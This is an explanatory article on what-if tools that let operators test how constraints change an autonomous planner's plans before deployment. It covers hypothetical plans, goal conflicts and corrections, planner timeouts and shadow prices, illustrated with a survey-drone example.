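# What-if tools for testing an autonomous system's constraints before deployment

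## What a what-if tool does and where it fits before deployment

A what-if tool is a program that lets a person change the limits on an autonomous system before deployment and see how the system's plans would change. The limit might be a battery reserve, an area that a drone must not enter, or a permission that a software agent holds. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory have designed such tools for future spacecraft. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with computing sequences of actions that reach a goal, have built them for delivery trucks and warehouse robots. These tools are needed because the effect of a limit is hard to predict from the limit itself. Adding five minutes to a battery reserve, for example, may change nothing, or may force the system to drop a whole task from the day's plan.

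### Terms and a running example

The *operator* is the person who sets the constraints and decides whether to deploy the system. A *constraint* is a condition on what the system may do or must achieve. Every acceptable plan must satisfy a *hard* constraint, whereas a plan may violate a *soft* one but incurs a penalty. The *constraint set* is all the constraints in force.

Planning researchers have a standard way to write down the distinction between hard and soft constraints. Most of them state their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and in its early versions a plan had to achieve every goal. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, proposed an extension for problems with more goals than any plan can achieve. In the extended language, a valid plan need not achieve a soft goal, and constraints on the course of a plan can also be hard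 or soft, according to the language page of the fifth International Planning Competition (IPC-5). Green, in *PDDL 3.0*, adds that each soft goal has a penalty for missing it, which lowers the quality of the plan.

A *planner* is a program that computes a plan, which is a sequence or schedule of actions. It works from the constraint set and a *planning model*, which formally describes the available actions, their effects, the resources and the starting state. The *plan space* is the set of all plans that the model and the constraint set allow. *Tightening* a constraint shrinks the plan space and *relaxing* one enlarges it. A *what-if query* is a request to show what happens if the operator adds, removes or changes a stated constraint.

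The running example is a survey drone that can fly for 60 minutes and must keep 10 minutes in reserve. The reserve is a hard constraint, so 50 minutes remain for work. The drone has four possible tasks, and the time listed for each includes travel.

| Task | Minutes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 |
| B | 25 | 6 |
| C | 15 | 4 |
| D | 30 | 7 |

The four tasks together would take 90 minutes, so the drone cannot do them all. Smith (2004) gave the usual description of this kind of problem in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*. The planner has many goals of differing value and must choose a subset that fits the time and resources. The problem arises routinely in planning for space telescopes and Mars rovers. The drone's best plan is to do A and D, which together take exactly 50 minutes and are worth 12.

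*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) defines a planning task as a set of actions with costs, a starting state, hard goals, soft goals and a bound *b* on total cost. A plan is any sequence of actions that achieves every hard goal at a total cost of no more than *b*. For the drone, cost is flying time, *b* is 50, and the four tasks are soft goals.

### Why the goals are often unsettled

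The table gives each task a value, such as 7 for D and 4 for C, as if someone had decided these values beforehand. Eifler and Hoffmann deliberately leave such values out of their definition because they assume that operators find it hard to state their preferences. This assumption goes back to David Smith, a planning researcher at NASA Ames Research Center.

Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, drew his argument from the Mars Exploration Rovers. During the first year of operations, geologists, atmospheric scientists, biologists and engineers met every Martian night to choose a rover's activities for the next day. They wanted more activities than the rover's time, energy and data storage allowed, and some of their requests conflicted. For instance, a visible-light image needs good illumination, while an infrared spectrometer needs to be cold and dark. The mission's planning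 software, MAPGEN, came into use only after the scientists had decided what they wanted. A specialist then placed activities on timelines while the program filled in details and flagged violated constraints.

Smith objected that the scientists could not decide this well without a planner. At the outset, he wrote, they "don't have a clear idea of what is achievable", or of how much each goal matters relative to the others. They find out by proposing options and examining them. A planner available from the start would let them see what each set of goals leads to while they can still change the goals.

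He drew three technical demands from this. The scientists must be able to constrain how the planner revises a plan, for example by keeping certain activities but moving one of them before 4pm. The planner should return several substantially different plans, since nobody yet knows which standard to judge them by. The scientists should also be able to ask hypothetical questions. If a scientist asks what would happen if the rover delayed an action until 4pm, a useful reply would be that later actions would also be delayed, so the rover could no longer photograph a particular rock in direct sunlight.

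People can pick out the parts they want to keep or change when they see a concrete plan. Smith thought that asking the scientists directly for their preferences at the start would annoy them and converge slowly, and that they might not be aware of some of their preferences.

Smith bases this argument on experience with one kind of mission and remarks that crew planning on the International Space Station works in much the same way. He ran no experiment, and later tool builders have mostly taken his view as a premise. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), for example, opens with it. Support for a different reason comes from a neighbouring field. *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop* (Liu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) studies optimisation software for tasks such as routing delivery vehicles. It points out that a mathematical model necessarily simplifies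 the real problem, so users need to adjust constraints to account for what the model omits. This would give operators a reason to iterate even if their goals were completely settled.

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, grant that the system could execute its first plan if the model matched the world exactly and the objective matched the operator's wishes exactly. The case for a what-if tool is therefore strongest where goals are disputed, models are rough and a bad plan would have serious consequences.

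### The exploration loop

Eifler and Hoffmann's tool is a working example of the loop. It runs in a web browser. In their example, two trucks with three units of fuel each must deliver packages, and every stretch of road uses one unit. The operator sees eleven properties a plan might have, such as delivering a package to a certain house or keeping the red truck off a certain road. One delivery is compulsory.

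The operator first ticks the properties the next plan must have. The planner treats these as hard goals and the rest as soft. The screen shows the plan as a list of actions and as an animation, along with which unticked properties the plan happens to satisfy and which it misses. In one run that enforced only the compulsory delivery, the plan happened to satisfy two other properties. The operator can ask why a property is missing, tick it, and run the planner again. The tool then shows a new plan or reports that no plan can have all the ticked properties. The operator compares the result with the previous one, keeps or drops the change, and repeats the process.

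Fouilhé and colleagues describe each pass as a record of the goals under consideration, the goals that the plan must meet, and one sample plan that meets them. If no plan can, the third entry is empty. Such a record makes it easy to return to an earlier state, which matters because operators backtrack as they explore. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, describe the process as a tree. The original model is the root, each added constraint starts a new branch, and the operator may visit the branches in any order. The operator keeps a change by continuing from its branch, or discards it by going back towards the root.

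An operator looking at the drone's plan of A and D may want to know how it would change with a 15-minute reserve, or if task C had to be included. The planner then computes a hypothetical plan, used only for comparison with the current one. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a recent tool that compares the two plans by total duration and number of actions, and lets the operator repeat the query as often as needed.

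In Eifler and Hoffmann's tool, the operator cannot change the starting state or the action definitions during the loop, so a wrong flying time for task D would distort every result. A planner may also run out of time or memory before it finds a plan. Krarup and colleagues therefore treat the planner as a *partial* function from models to plans, meaning that it returns nothing for some models. An operator who gets no plan back should not conclude that the constraint is impossible to meet unless the planner has proved that no plan exists.

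The last caution matters most for deployment. Krarup and colleagues warn that a constraint that led to a satisfactory plan may not do so from a different starting state or with a different goal. An operator who chooses a reserve after looking at one day's survey has tested it only for that day. The drone may fly with the same reserve on very different days, including the rare ones when that reserve leads to an unwanted result.

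The loop can end with the operator accepting the planner's proposal, or concluding that the model is deficient and that a plan of their own is better. Krarup and colleagues count both as proper endings. The second can be more valuable, since it exposes a fault in the model before the system is deployed.

### Three questions an operator can ask

"What if I change this constraint?" can mean at least three things, and tools differ in which of them they handle.

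The simplest meaning is *what plan results*. The planner runs again under the changed constraint set and returns one plan, which proves that the new set is workable and gives the operator something concrete to look at. But Eifler and colleagues point out that the new plan may differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the change. Many plans usually satisfy the same constraints, so an operator who sees a task vanish from the new plan cannot tell whether the constraint ruled it out or the planner happened to return a plan without it.

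To settle that, the operator has to ask what every allowed plan has in common. Eifler and colleagues say that one property of plans entails another if every plan in the plan space that has the first also has the second. In their example, three packages await delivery and only one truck has fuel, 13 units of it. Delivering the first package then entails failing to deliver at least one of the other two, and no cleverer plan can avoid this. With 16 units of fuel the entailment no longer holds, because the extra fuel allows plans that were impossible with 13.

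In general, relaxing a constraint may remove entailments but never adds any, because it can only allow more plans, and an entailment must hold for all of them. Tightening a constraint may add entailments but never removes any. Computing these answers takes more computation than finding a single new plan. It requires finding conflicts, which are the smallest groups of goals that no plan can achieve together, and corrections, which are the smallest groups of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable.

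Both questions leave out uncertainty in the model. The drone's plan takes exactly 50 minutes only if every task takes as long as the table states, and a headwind would change that. An operator may therefore ask *how the plan will turn out in an uncertain world*. A reserve is a crude way to allow for uncertainty in advance. Lecture slides from NASA Ames (2013) describe the same approach for rovers, called conservative planning, which means assuming that resource levels are lower than they seem, that actions take longer, and even that the rover and the obstacles around it are bigger than they are. This keeps the planning problem manageable, but it does not show how much safety a given margin adds.

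The operator needs a forecast for that. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) proposes a workflow for an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton that separates the quick check from the forecast. Scientists first change the goals and get immediate feedback based on the most likely course of events. Simulations then show the range of possible outcomes on board, and the team adjusts the goals if some outcomes come too close to an undesired limit. JPL, where most of these researchers work, calls the technique Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a plan many times under randomly drawn conditions. For the drone, such a forecast would estimate how often the plan of A and D uses some of the reserve, which neither a new plan nor an entailment can do.

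### Exploration and monitoring

In the workflow of Castano and colleagues, the goals are sent to the spacecraft only once the team is satisfied with the forecasts. The onboard software may then change its plan in response to events that people on the ground do not yet know about, so a separate team has to reconstruct what the spacecraft did and why. That work is monitoring a system already in operation, as distinct from exploring plans that it might carry out.

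A runtime monitor is a program that checks a running system against a rule. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes how it follows the execution step by step and returns one of three verdicts: the rule holds, the rule is broken, or the observations so far are not enough to decide. Take the rule that the drone's battery must never fall below ten minutes of flying time before landing. While the drone is in the air with enough charge, the only sound verdict is "undecided", because the battery could still run low. The verdict becomes final when the charge falls below ten minutes or the drone lands.

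Monitors and what-if tools have almost opposite strengths. A monitor can work without a planning model, as Bollig notes, and it checks what actually happens, including headwinds, but it covers only the flights that take place. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes this as precise information with limited coverage. A what-if tool can test plans that the drone will never fly, but only as the model describes them. The timing also differs. A monitor that detects a violation can switch a robot into a recovery mode, which for the drone might mean an immediate return to base, but by then the drone has already used the minutes.

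An operator would normally want both because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, checks at design time depend on models and assumptions, and nobody can completely anticipate the conditions a system will meet. The paper proposes turning the properties that engineers verified beforehand into monitors that run during operation, each traceable to the requirement it came from. The drone's ten-minute reserve could be both an input to the planner before take-off and a rule that a monitor checks in flight.

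## Recomputing the plan under a changed constraint

The most direct way to answer a what-if query is to change the planning model, run the planner again and compare the new plan with the old one. Krarup and colleagues developed this method in detail for constraints that an operator adds. They start from *contrastive* questions, which ask "why X rather than Y?", where X is something in the current plan and Y, the *foil*, is what the operator expected instead.

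### From a question to a hypothetical plan

An operator who sees the drone's plan of A and D might ask why the drone does D rather than B. The tool takes this question, the planning model and the current plan as input. It turns the foil, B, into a constraint φ that every plan either satisfies or violates, in this case "the plan includes task B". The tool then builds a *restricted model*, Π × φ, from the original model Π. By definition, any plan for Π × φ is a plan for Π that also satisfies φ.

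The planner solves the restricted model, and its solution is the hypothetical plan. VAL, a separate plan validator, checks this plan against the original model. The interface then shows the original and hypothetical plans side by side and uses colours to mark actions that are new, missing or moved to another time.

For the drone, B and D together take 55 minutes, so a plan with B has no room for D. The hypothetical plan is therefore A and B, which takes 45 minutes, leaves five unused, and is worth 11 instead of 12. The operator only had to specify B, because a foil can be a fragment of a plan and the planner fills in the rest.

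The constraint goes into the model, not the planner's code, so any planner that supports the modelling language can recompute the plan, including one the operator already trusts. VAL's check can catch faults in the translation but not in the original model.

### The questions people ask

To find out which constraints such a tool should support, Krarup and colleagues showed three animated plans to 15 people with no background in planning. The plans showed a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot placing objects on a grid. The participants wrote down every question they could think of, 168 in all, and the researchers sorted 151 of these into seven types.

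| Question | Constraint that the tool adds | Number asked |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | Leave it out | 75 |
| Why this action at this point and not another one? | Do the other one at this point | 35 |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | Include it | 17 |
| Why does this action come before (or after) that one? | Reverse the order | 10 |
| Why does this action happen outside a certain time window? | Allow it only inside the window | 6 |
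| Why does this action happen at this time? | Do it earlier or later by at least a stated amount | 6 |
| Why does this action not happen in a certain time window? | Do it inside the window | 2 |

Of the other 17, 11 were "what" or "how" questions, and 6 were "why" questions about something other than the plan, such as a square that changed colour in the animation.

The researchers conclude that about 90% of the questions were contrastive, but their own choices account for some of that figure. For two of the three animations, they told participants to ask only about decisions in the plan, although the unrestricted round gave much the same result: 65 of its 67 questions were "why" questions. When a question named no alternative, the researchers supplied one, reading "why did it do this?" as "why did it do this rather than not do it?" But someone who asks why a robot went to a certain shelf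 may want to know what the trip was for, and showing them a plan without the trip answers that only indirectly.

All seven types concern the choice and timing of actions. The participants watched plans and set no limits themselves, so the list contains no questions about a battery reserve or the value of a goal. It is a good guide to what people ask about a finished plan, but a weaker guide to what an operator would ask when choosing constraints.

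### One question translated in full

The paper's main example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, must deliver two pallets. A robot has to set up a shelf before any robot can unload a pallet there, and it cannot set up a shelf while carrying a pallet. Two robots cannot be in the same place at once. In the original plan, Tom sets up both shelves and Jerry carries both pallets, which takes 20.003 units of time. Early in this plan, Tom visits shelf 6, where pallet 2 is located, so an operator might ask why Tom does not load it.

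Goals in PDDL describe conditions that must hold at the end of a plan, and the language offers no direct way to demand that a particular action occur. The tool gets round this by making the action leave a mark:

1. It adds a new kind of fact to the model, *has_done_load_pallet*, which can hold for any combination of robot, pallet and shelf. At the start it holds for none of them.
2. It replaces the loading action with a copy that has the same duration, conditions and effects, plus one more effect. When a robot finishes loading a pallet at a shelf, the new fact becomes true for that robot, pallet and shelf.
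3. It adds one goal. If G is the original set of goals, the new set is G′ = G ∪ {*has_done_load_pallet*(Tom, pallet 2, shelf 6)}.

The new goal requires Tom to load pallet 2 at shelf 6. The hypothetical plan takes 23.502 time units, about 3.5 more than the original, because Tom sets up both shelves first and then has to go back to shelf 6 for the pallet, while Jerry waits in the adjacent location for about 11 units until shelf 6 is free. The interface highlights which actions differ, but the operator has to compare the two lists to work out why the new plan takes longer.

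To forbid an action, the tool adds a fact that is true at the start and must still be true at the end, then makes the forbidden action set that fact to false. In the original plan, Tom ends by moving to shelf 2, which looks pointless because its work is finished. When the operator forbids the move, the plan again grows to 23.502 units, because Tom then blocks Jerry's way to shelf 1.

Small differences in the wording of a question can change the answer. Suppose the operator asks why Tom sets up shelf 6 *rather than* loading pallet 2 at that moment. For this type of question, the tool keeps the plan up to that point, swaps the action and replans from there. No plan exists, because both robots now hold pallets and neither can set up a shelf to put one down. The earlier query produced a plan in which Tom loads pallet 2 later, but an operator might conclude from this answer that Tom cannot load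 it at all.

A hypothetical plan can also satisfy a constraint without serving its purpose. When Krarup and colleagues required Tom to set up shelf 4, the planner returned a plan in which Tom sets up the shelf but no robot uses it. They then tried a stricter translation that required the action to contribute to a goal through a chain of later actions. In the resulting plan, Tom puts pallet 1 down on shelf 4 and picks it up again, although the plan would still work without this detour. An operator who looks only at the longer duration could easily overestimate how much time using shelf 4 sensibly would add.

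### Adding one constraint after another

Each new constraint extends a branch of the tree of models, so Π × φ₁ leads to Π × φ₁ × φ₂. A plan found anywhere on a branch is valid for every model between that point and the root. With an optimal planner, the best value can therefore only stay the same or fall along a branch. For the drone, requiring B lowers the best value from 12 to 11. Requiring C as well lowers it to 10, with B and C as the plan. If the operator adds D instead of C, no valid plan exists, and it makes sense to return to an earlier model.

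In practice, operators add constraints in steps because each answer tends to prompt the next question. An operator who knew all the constraints beforehand could impose them together and get the same restricted model. Krarup and colleagues point out that working in steps also helps with questions that the modelling language cannot express directly. For example, an operator may feel that a pallet takes too long to arrive without being able to say how long would be acceptable. The operator can find out by moving the loading and unloading closer together, one constraint at a time. In principle, a long enough series of constraints can single out any valid plan.

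### Why relaxing is different

Everything so far depends on a plan for a tightened model also being valid in the original. If the operator raises the drone's reserve from 10 minutes to 15, 45 minutes remain for work. Two plans now tie for best, A with B and C with D, each worth 11. Both are also valid under the old reserve, so the operator could fly either and give up only value.

Lowering the reserve to 5 minutes leaves 55 minutes for work. The best plan becomes B and D, worth 13, but it breaks the 10-minute rule. A check against the original model would correctly reject it, so the tool has to check it against the relaxed model instead. The operator then has to decide whether the smaller reserve is acceptable before anyone uses the plan. The restricted models of Krarup and colleagues cannot represent such a change, because by definition they allow only plans that the original model already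 allows.

One example comes from robot motion planning, which computes how a robot should move its body from one position to another. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues simulated a robot that had to grasp a water tap, with a limit on how far it could move between consecutive points of its path. The planner failed. Their tool then solved the problem again for every combination of constraints to keep or drop, and reported that a path would exist without the movement limit and with the target 0.15 metres from its original position. This path helps diagnose the problem, but the robot should not follow it. It avoids collisions but leaves the hand in the wrong place. Trying every combination also takes a lot of computation, since 20 constraints have over a million combinations, which is one reason to look for conflicts directly.

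### How long an answer takes

Every query needs at least one more run of the planner. In the preprint of their paper, Krarup and colleagues measured the extra time with 840 randomly generated questions about twelve benchmark problems. The problems involved scheduling a crew on a space station, moving and stacking crates, and taking passengers up and down in lifts. Adding the constraint to the model took negligible time. The planner then had three minutes for each restricted model, or six minutes for one especially hard problem. Compared with the original model, the median time to find a first plan did not rise by as much as four seconds on any of the twelve problems, and on one it fell by about a minute.

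The times varied widely, however. Planning the original version of the hardest problem took 245 seconds. Forbidding one action added 117 seconds, while replacing one action saved almost all of the 245 seconds, probably because a replacement fixes the early part of the plan and leaves less to compute. The timings exclude 86 questions for which the planner found no plan within the limit. An operator should therefore expect to wait about as long as the original plan took, and sometimes much longer.

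In another experiment, the researchers added up to twelve random constraints, one after another, to each of 30 problems, as an operator would along one branch of the tree. Each run had a limit of five minutes. The planner could still solve 20 of the problems with all twelve constraints. On three problems it failed at the fifth constraint or earlier, which matters because participants in the researchers' second study asked roughly five questions each when they had the full tool. When planning became much slower, a single constraint was usually responsible. In 26 of the 30 problems, the researchers found no statistically significant growth in planning time as they added constraints, but with at most twelve steps per problem, the test could easily miss a moderate trend.

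It is hard to predict which constraints will slow the planner. A constraint can remove the plans that were easy to find, but it can also close off dead ends and speed up the search. Krarup and colleagues note that problems of this kind tend to be hardest near the border between solvable and unsolvable. An operator who keeps raising a reserve to find the highest level the day's plan allows is moving towards that border, so the planner is most likely to run out of time near the limit the operator is trying to find.

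### When the planner misses a plan

With an optimal planner, adding a constraint can never produce a better plan, since every plan that satisfies the constraint was already available. Practical planners, however, often return plans that are valid but not optimal. Suppose such a planner first assigns the drone A and C, worth 9. The operator then requires B, and the planner returns A and B, worth 11. Requiring B lowers the best possible score by one, because the best plan without the constraint is A and D, worth 12. The score rose by two only because the first plan was not optimal.

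The comparison can also overstate the constraint's effect. If the planner finds A and D at first but only B and C once B is required, the constraint seems to lower the score by two points instead of one. In either case, the difference between the two plans reflects luck in the search as well as the constraint.

On the harder benchmark problems of Krarup and colleagues, many of the constraints led to better plans than the original, even though they were chosen at random. The largest improvement shortened a plan of about 256 time units by about 85, or a third. The researchers count such improvements as an advantage of their method, because questioning a plan can improve it. To benefit, the operator has to recognize that the better plan is also valid in the original model, so they can adopt it as the new baseline and drop the constraint that produced it.

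Failures are more serious. In the timing experiment, the researchers discarded and replaced any question that the planner could prove to have no solution, so it is unknown whether plans exist for the 86 questions on which it failed. Some probably have none. For two small crew-scheduling problems, the planner failed on all ten questions that forbade an action. The original plan for one of these problems contained only 12 actions, several of which may have been indispensable. But 29 of the 86 failures came from the hard problem that had already used more than four minutes of its six-minute limit without any added constraint, and a little more time might have been enough for those.

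Brandão and colleagues give two examples of plans that a planner missed in this way. In one, a planner limited to 10 seconds sent the robot along one route to a shelf, and a simulated user asked why the robot did not pass to the left of a table. The tool reran the planner with a longer limit, found a path close to the expected one, and reported that the planner could reach it with a limit of 30 seconds. In the other, a planner that improves on a rough initial path found no way to move the robot's arm from above a table to below it when it started from a straight line, but succeeded when it started from a different path.

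These are single simulated cases, so they show that such misses occur but not how often. They suggest rerunning the planner with more time or from another starting point before concluding that the constraint caused the failure. Finding a plan on the rerun would rule out the constraint as the cause, but another failure would not confirm it.

### Hybrid systems and repeated replanning

The difficulty grows for *hybrid systems*, which combine discrete actions with continuous change. A drone is a hybrid system if the model tracks how its battery drains during flight, instead of subtracting a fixed number of minutes for each task. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, a doctoral thesis, applies the method of hypothetical plans to such models. It covers questions about particular actions, how many times an action may occur, and whether the plan could take less time or use fewer actions.

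After finding a first hypothetical plan, the tool described in the thesis repeatedly changes the model and replans to look for a plan that does better on total duration or number of actions. It uses bisection, a general technique for finding a threshold by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose the operator wants the shortest drone plan that includes B and one other task, and the planner first returns A and B, at 45 minutes. B alone takes 25 minutes, so the shortest duration is between 25 and 45. The tool searches for a plan of at most 35 minutes, and none exists. It then tries 40 minutes, the midpoint of the remaining interval, and gets B and C. A final test at 37.5 minutes finds no plan, so the shortest plan takes more than 37.5 minutes and at most 40.

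This gives the operator a fairer comparison, because how much the constraint appears to lengthen the plan no longer depends on a poor first answer. But each halving relies on the planner failing only when no plan meets the limit. If the tool mistakes a timeout for proof that no plan exists, it will raise the limit and may settle for a longer plan than necessary. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* therefore claims only that the tool finds the best plan the underlying planner can provide. The tool works with two different planners and lets the operator compare their results, which offers some protection against either one missing a better plan.

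More computing time cannot remove the problem entirely. Planning for hybrid systems is in general *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. The thesis therefore proposes a separate way to prove that there is no plan, called *bounded reachability analysis*. It works out which states a system can reach within a fixed number of steps. If none of those states meets the goals and constraints, the operator knows that no plan within that limit exists, though a longer one might.

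## Finding which constraints conflict and what relaxing one gains

Conflicts and corrections compactly record which combinations of goals can be met together. Comparing two plans does not show whether one goal rules out another, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

### Conflicts and corrections

Let G be the set of goals the operator is considering, and let τ(S) be the planning task in which every goal in S is mandatory. Fouilhé and colleagues use these definitions:

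- A set C ⊆ G is a *conflict* if τ(C) has no plan, but τ(C′) has one for every proper subset C′ of C.
- A set R ⊆ G is a *correction* if τ(G \ R) has a plan, but τ(G \ R′) has none for every proper subset R′ of R.

In both cases, every member of the set is necessary, but a smaller such set may exist. The drone, for example, has conflicts of two sizes. With 50 minutes for work, its conflicts are {B,D}, which takes 55 minutes, {A,B,C}, which takes 60, and {A,C,D}, which takes 65. Removing any one task from a conflict leaves tasks that fit. A, B and D do not fit together either, but they are not a conflict, because B and D already exceed 50 minutes without A.

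There are five corrections, and each leaves a pair of tasks that the drone can fly:

| Tasks to drop | Tasks that remain | Minutes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | A, D | 50 | 12 |
| A, B | C, D | 45 | 11 |
| C, D | A, B | 45 | 11 |
| A, D | B, C | 40 | 10 |
| B, D | A, C | 35 | 9 |

The conflicts determine the corrections. No plan can achieve all the goals in a conflict, and every unsolvable set of goals contains a conflict. Dropping a set of goals R therefore makes the remaining goals achievable exactly when R contains at least one goal from each conflict. Such an R is a *hitting set* of the conflicts, and the corrections are the minimal hitting sets. For example, {A,B} is a correction because dropping B breaks up {B,D}, dropping A breaks up {A,C,D}, and dropping either one breaks up {A,B,C}. Dropping A and C would not work, since B and D would remain.

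Conversely, each conflict is a minimal hitting set of the corrections. Liffiton, Previti and colleagues (2015), in *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration*, credit this result to Reiter and to de Kleer and Williams, who studied how to diagnose faulty equipment. In diagnosis, a conflict is a minimal group of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. A correction corresponds to a diagnosis, a minimal group of components whose failure would explain the observations.

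*A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) applies the same idea to the choice of goals. According to the paper, if the user's preferences among goals are unknown, a planner should return every *non-dominated* plan, meaning every plan whose goals are not a proper subset of those another plan achieves. For the drone, these plans achieve the five pairs of goals in the table. The pair A and C is included, although its value is only 9, because no plan achieves A, C and another goal.

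Conflicts can also involve conditions on the course of a plan, such as "deliver package 1 before package 2". Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues (2020), in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, translate each condition into a small automaton that tracks whether the plan has met it so far, and add a goal that the automaton must end in an accepting state. Required sequences and forbidden roads can then appear in a conflict alongside ordinary goals. In one example, the operator asks why package 1 does not arrive before package 2. The answer is that a truck would then have to load package 1 more than once, or the second truck would have to use a road the operator wanted it to avoid.

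### Computing them

MARCO, an algorithm that Liffiton and colleagues describe, finds all the conflicts and corrections without testing every combination. It needs only some way to check whether a given set of constraints has a solution, and for planning goals a planner can do this. The algorithm keeps a map of the combinations whose status is still unknown and repeats four steps:

1. Pick any combination from the map.
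2. Check whether it has a solution.
3. If it has none, remove members until only a conflict is left. If it has one, add members until nothing more fits. The goals left outside are then a correction.
4. Cross off the map everything that the result settles. Any combination that contains a conflict is unsolvable, and any part of a solvable combination is solvable.

The drone's four tasks have 16 combinations, counting the empty one. A possible run looks like this:

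| Combination picked | Fits in 50 minutes? | Result | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | No | Conflict {B,D} | 12 |
| C | Yes | Grows to A, C; correction {B,D} | 8 |
| A, B, C | No | Conflict {A,B,C} | 7 |
| D | Yes | Grows to A, D; correction {B,C} | 5 |
| A, C, D | No | Conflict {A,C,D} | 4 |
| B | Yes | Grows to A, B; correction {C,D} | 2 |
| B, C | Yes | Correction {A,D} | 1 |
| C, D | Yes | Correction {A,B} | 0 |

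The algorithm stores the map as a logical formula with one true-or-false variable per goal. For the conflict {B,D}, it adds the clause "leave out B or D", and for the workable pair A and C, it adds "include B or D". The search is complete when no combination satisfies all the clauses. Picking the next combination takes a call to a logic solver but no planning. The planner runs in steps 2 and 3.

Each pass of MARCO produces a new conflict or correction, so an operator can start reading results before the search ends. An older algorithm, CAMUS, first collects all the corrections and then derives the conflicts as their hitting sets. If there are too many corrections, it never gets to the conflicts. CPMpy, a Python library for constraint problems, includes a version of MARCO that can return both conflicts and corrections.

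A planner timeout does more harm here than in a single query because it can distort many later answers. If the tool treated a timeout on tasks C and D as proof that no plan exists, it would report a conflict even though the two tasks fit in 45 minutes. It would also rule out every combination that contains both.

Planning has a further shortcut, because the goals do not change which states the system can reach. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues search those states once, within the cost limit, and then identify which goals can be met together. They compared this with earlier methods that ran the planner separately for each set of goals, using 1,600 planning tasks. Each task had 30 minutes of computing time and a cost limit equal to the cost of its best known plan. The best earlier method found all the conflicts in 901 tasks, and the new one did so in 1,533.

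### What enforcing a goal would cost

Fouilhé and colleagues give rules for turning a list of conflicts into answers to an operator's questions about a particular plan. They collected the types of question by interviewing future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company.

Let T be the goals that the current plan achieves, F the goals that it misses, and Q the missed goals that the operator asks about. The answer to "What if I enforce Q?" is

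min { C \ Q : C is a conflict and C ⊆ T ∪ Q },

where "min" means keeping only the sets that contain no other set in the collection. In words, the tool looks for conflicts made up entirely of goals the plan already achieves and goals the operator wants to add. It then removes the added goals, and the operator cannot keep all of what is left.

Suppose the plan achieves A and D, and the operator asks about enforcing B. The only conflict within {A,B,D} is {B,D}, and removing B leaves {D}, so enforcing B means giving up D. If the rule returns no sets, the operator can add the goal without losing anything. If it returns the empty set, the requested goals cannot be achieved together, as happens when the operator asks to enforce both B and D.

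"How can I achieve Q?" uses the corrections instead:

min { R \ F : R is a correction and R ∩ Q = ∅ }.

The tool takes every correction that leaves the requested goals in place and drops from each one any members that the plan already misses. For B, the corrections are {A,D} and {C,D}. The plan already misses C, so these become {A,D} and {D}. Only {D} is minimal, so the operator again has to give up D.

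The two rules give different-looking answers once a conflict has three members. If the operator asks about C instead, the what-if rule returns {A,D}, and the how rule returns {A} and {D}. Both answers mean that the drone can do C with either A or D, but not with both. The sample wording for the what-if answer is "You could no longer satisfy any of the goal sets". An operator could easily misread this as losing both A and D, while the how answer is harder to misunderstand.

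Fouilhé and colleagues also support the question "Can B be satisfied?", which they answer with yes or no. They assume that the person asking does not want to give anything up, because the human planners whose sample answers they collected never suggested it. For the plan A and D, the answer is therefore no, although the drone could do B if it gave up D. An operator who stops there may drop B without considering that trade.

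### One plan or all plans

A conflict such as {B,D} holds for every plan, but a hypothetical plan is a single example and can mislead even when it is optimal. If the operator requires C, an optimal planner replaces the original plan of A and D with C and D, worth 11. It drops A because C and D are worth more than A and C, which would also fit, taking only 35 minutes together. An operator who compares the two plans could wrongly conclude that C rules out A.

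An operator can learn from a conflict that B rules out D, but not that the best remaining plan takes 45 minutes and is worth 11, because a conflict includes no schedule or value. An operator choosing constraints therefore has reason to look at both the conflict, to learn what B makes impossible, and the hypothetical plan, to see what the drone would do instead.

### Pricing the reserve

The conflicts above assume a reserve of 10 minutes. An operator may also want to know what the drone could gain from a smaller reserve, ignoring the risk the reserve guards against. The table adds a reserve of zero to the earlier cases. The last column shows the value if partly completed tasks counted for a proportional part of their value.

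| Reserve | Minutes for work | Best plan | Value | Value with divisible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45 | A, B or C, D | 11 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 50 | A, D | 12 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 55 | B, D | 13 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 60 | A, B, C | 15 | 15 |

Cutting the reserve from 10 minutes to 5 gains one point. Cutting the remaining 5 minutes gains two more, because that frees enough time for a third task.

Optimisation has a standard tool for such questions, the *shadow price*: the rate at which the best value rises as a limit loosens. It comes from linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of quantities under linear limits. With divisible tasks, the drone's problem is a linear programme. If x_A is the fraction of task A that the drone completes, and likewise for the others, the task is to maximise

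5x_A + 6x_B + 4x_C + 7x_D

subject to 20x_A + 25x_B + 15x_C + 30x_D ≤ 50, with every fraction between 0 and 1. The drone should start with the tasks worth most per minute. C is worth 0.267 a minute, A 0.25, B 0.24 and D 0.233. C and A take 35 minutes, and the remaining 15 cover 60% of B, for a total of 12.6. Any extra minute would go to B, so the shadow price of a minute is 0.24. It stays at 0.24 until B is complete, at 60 minutes.

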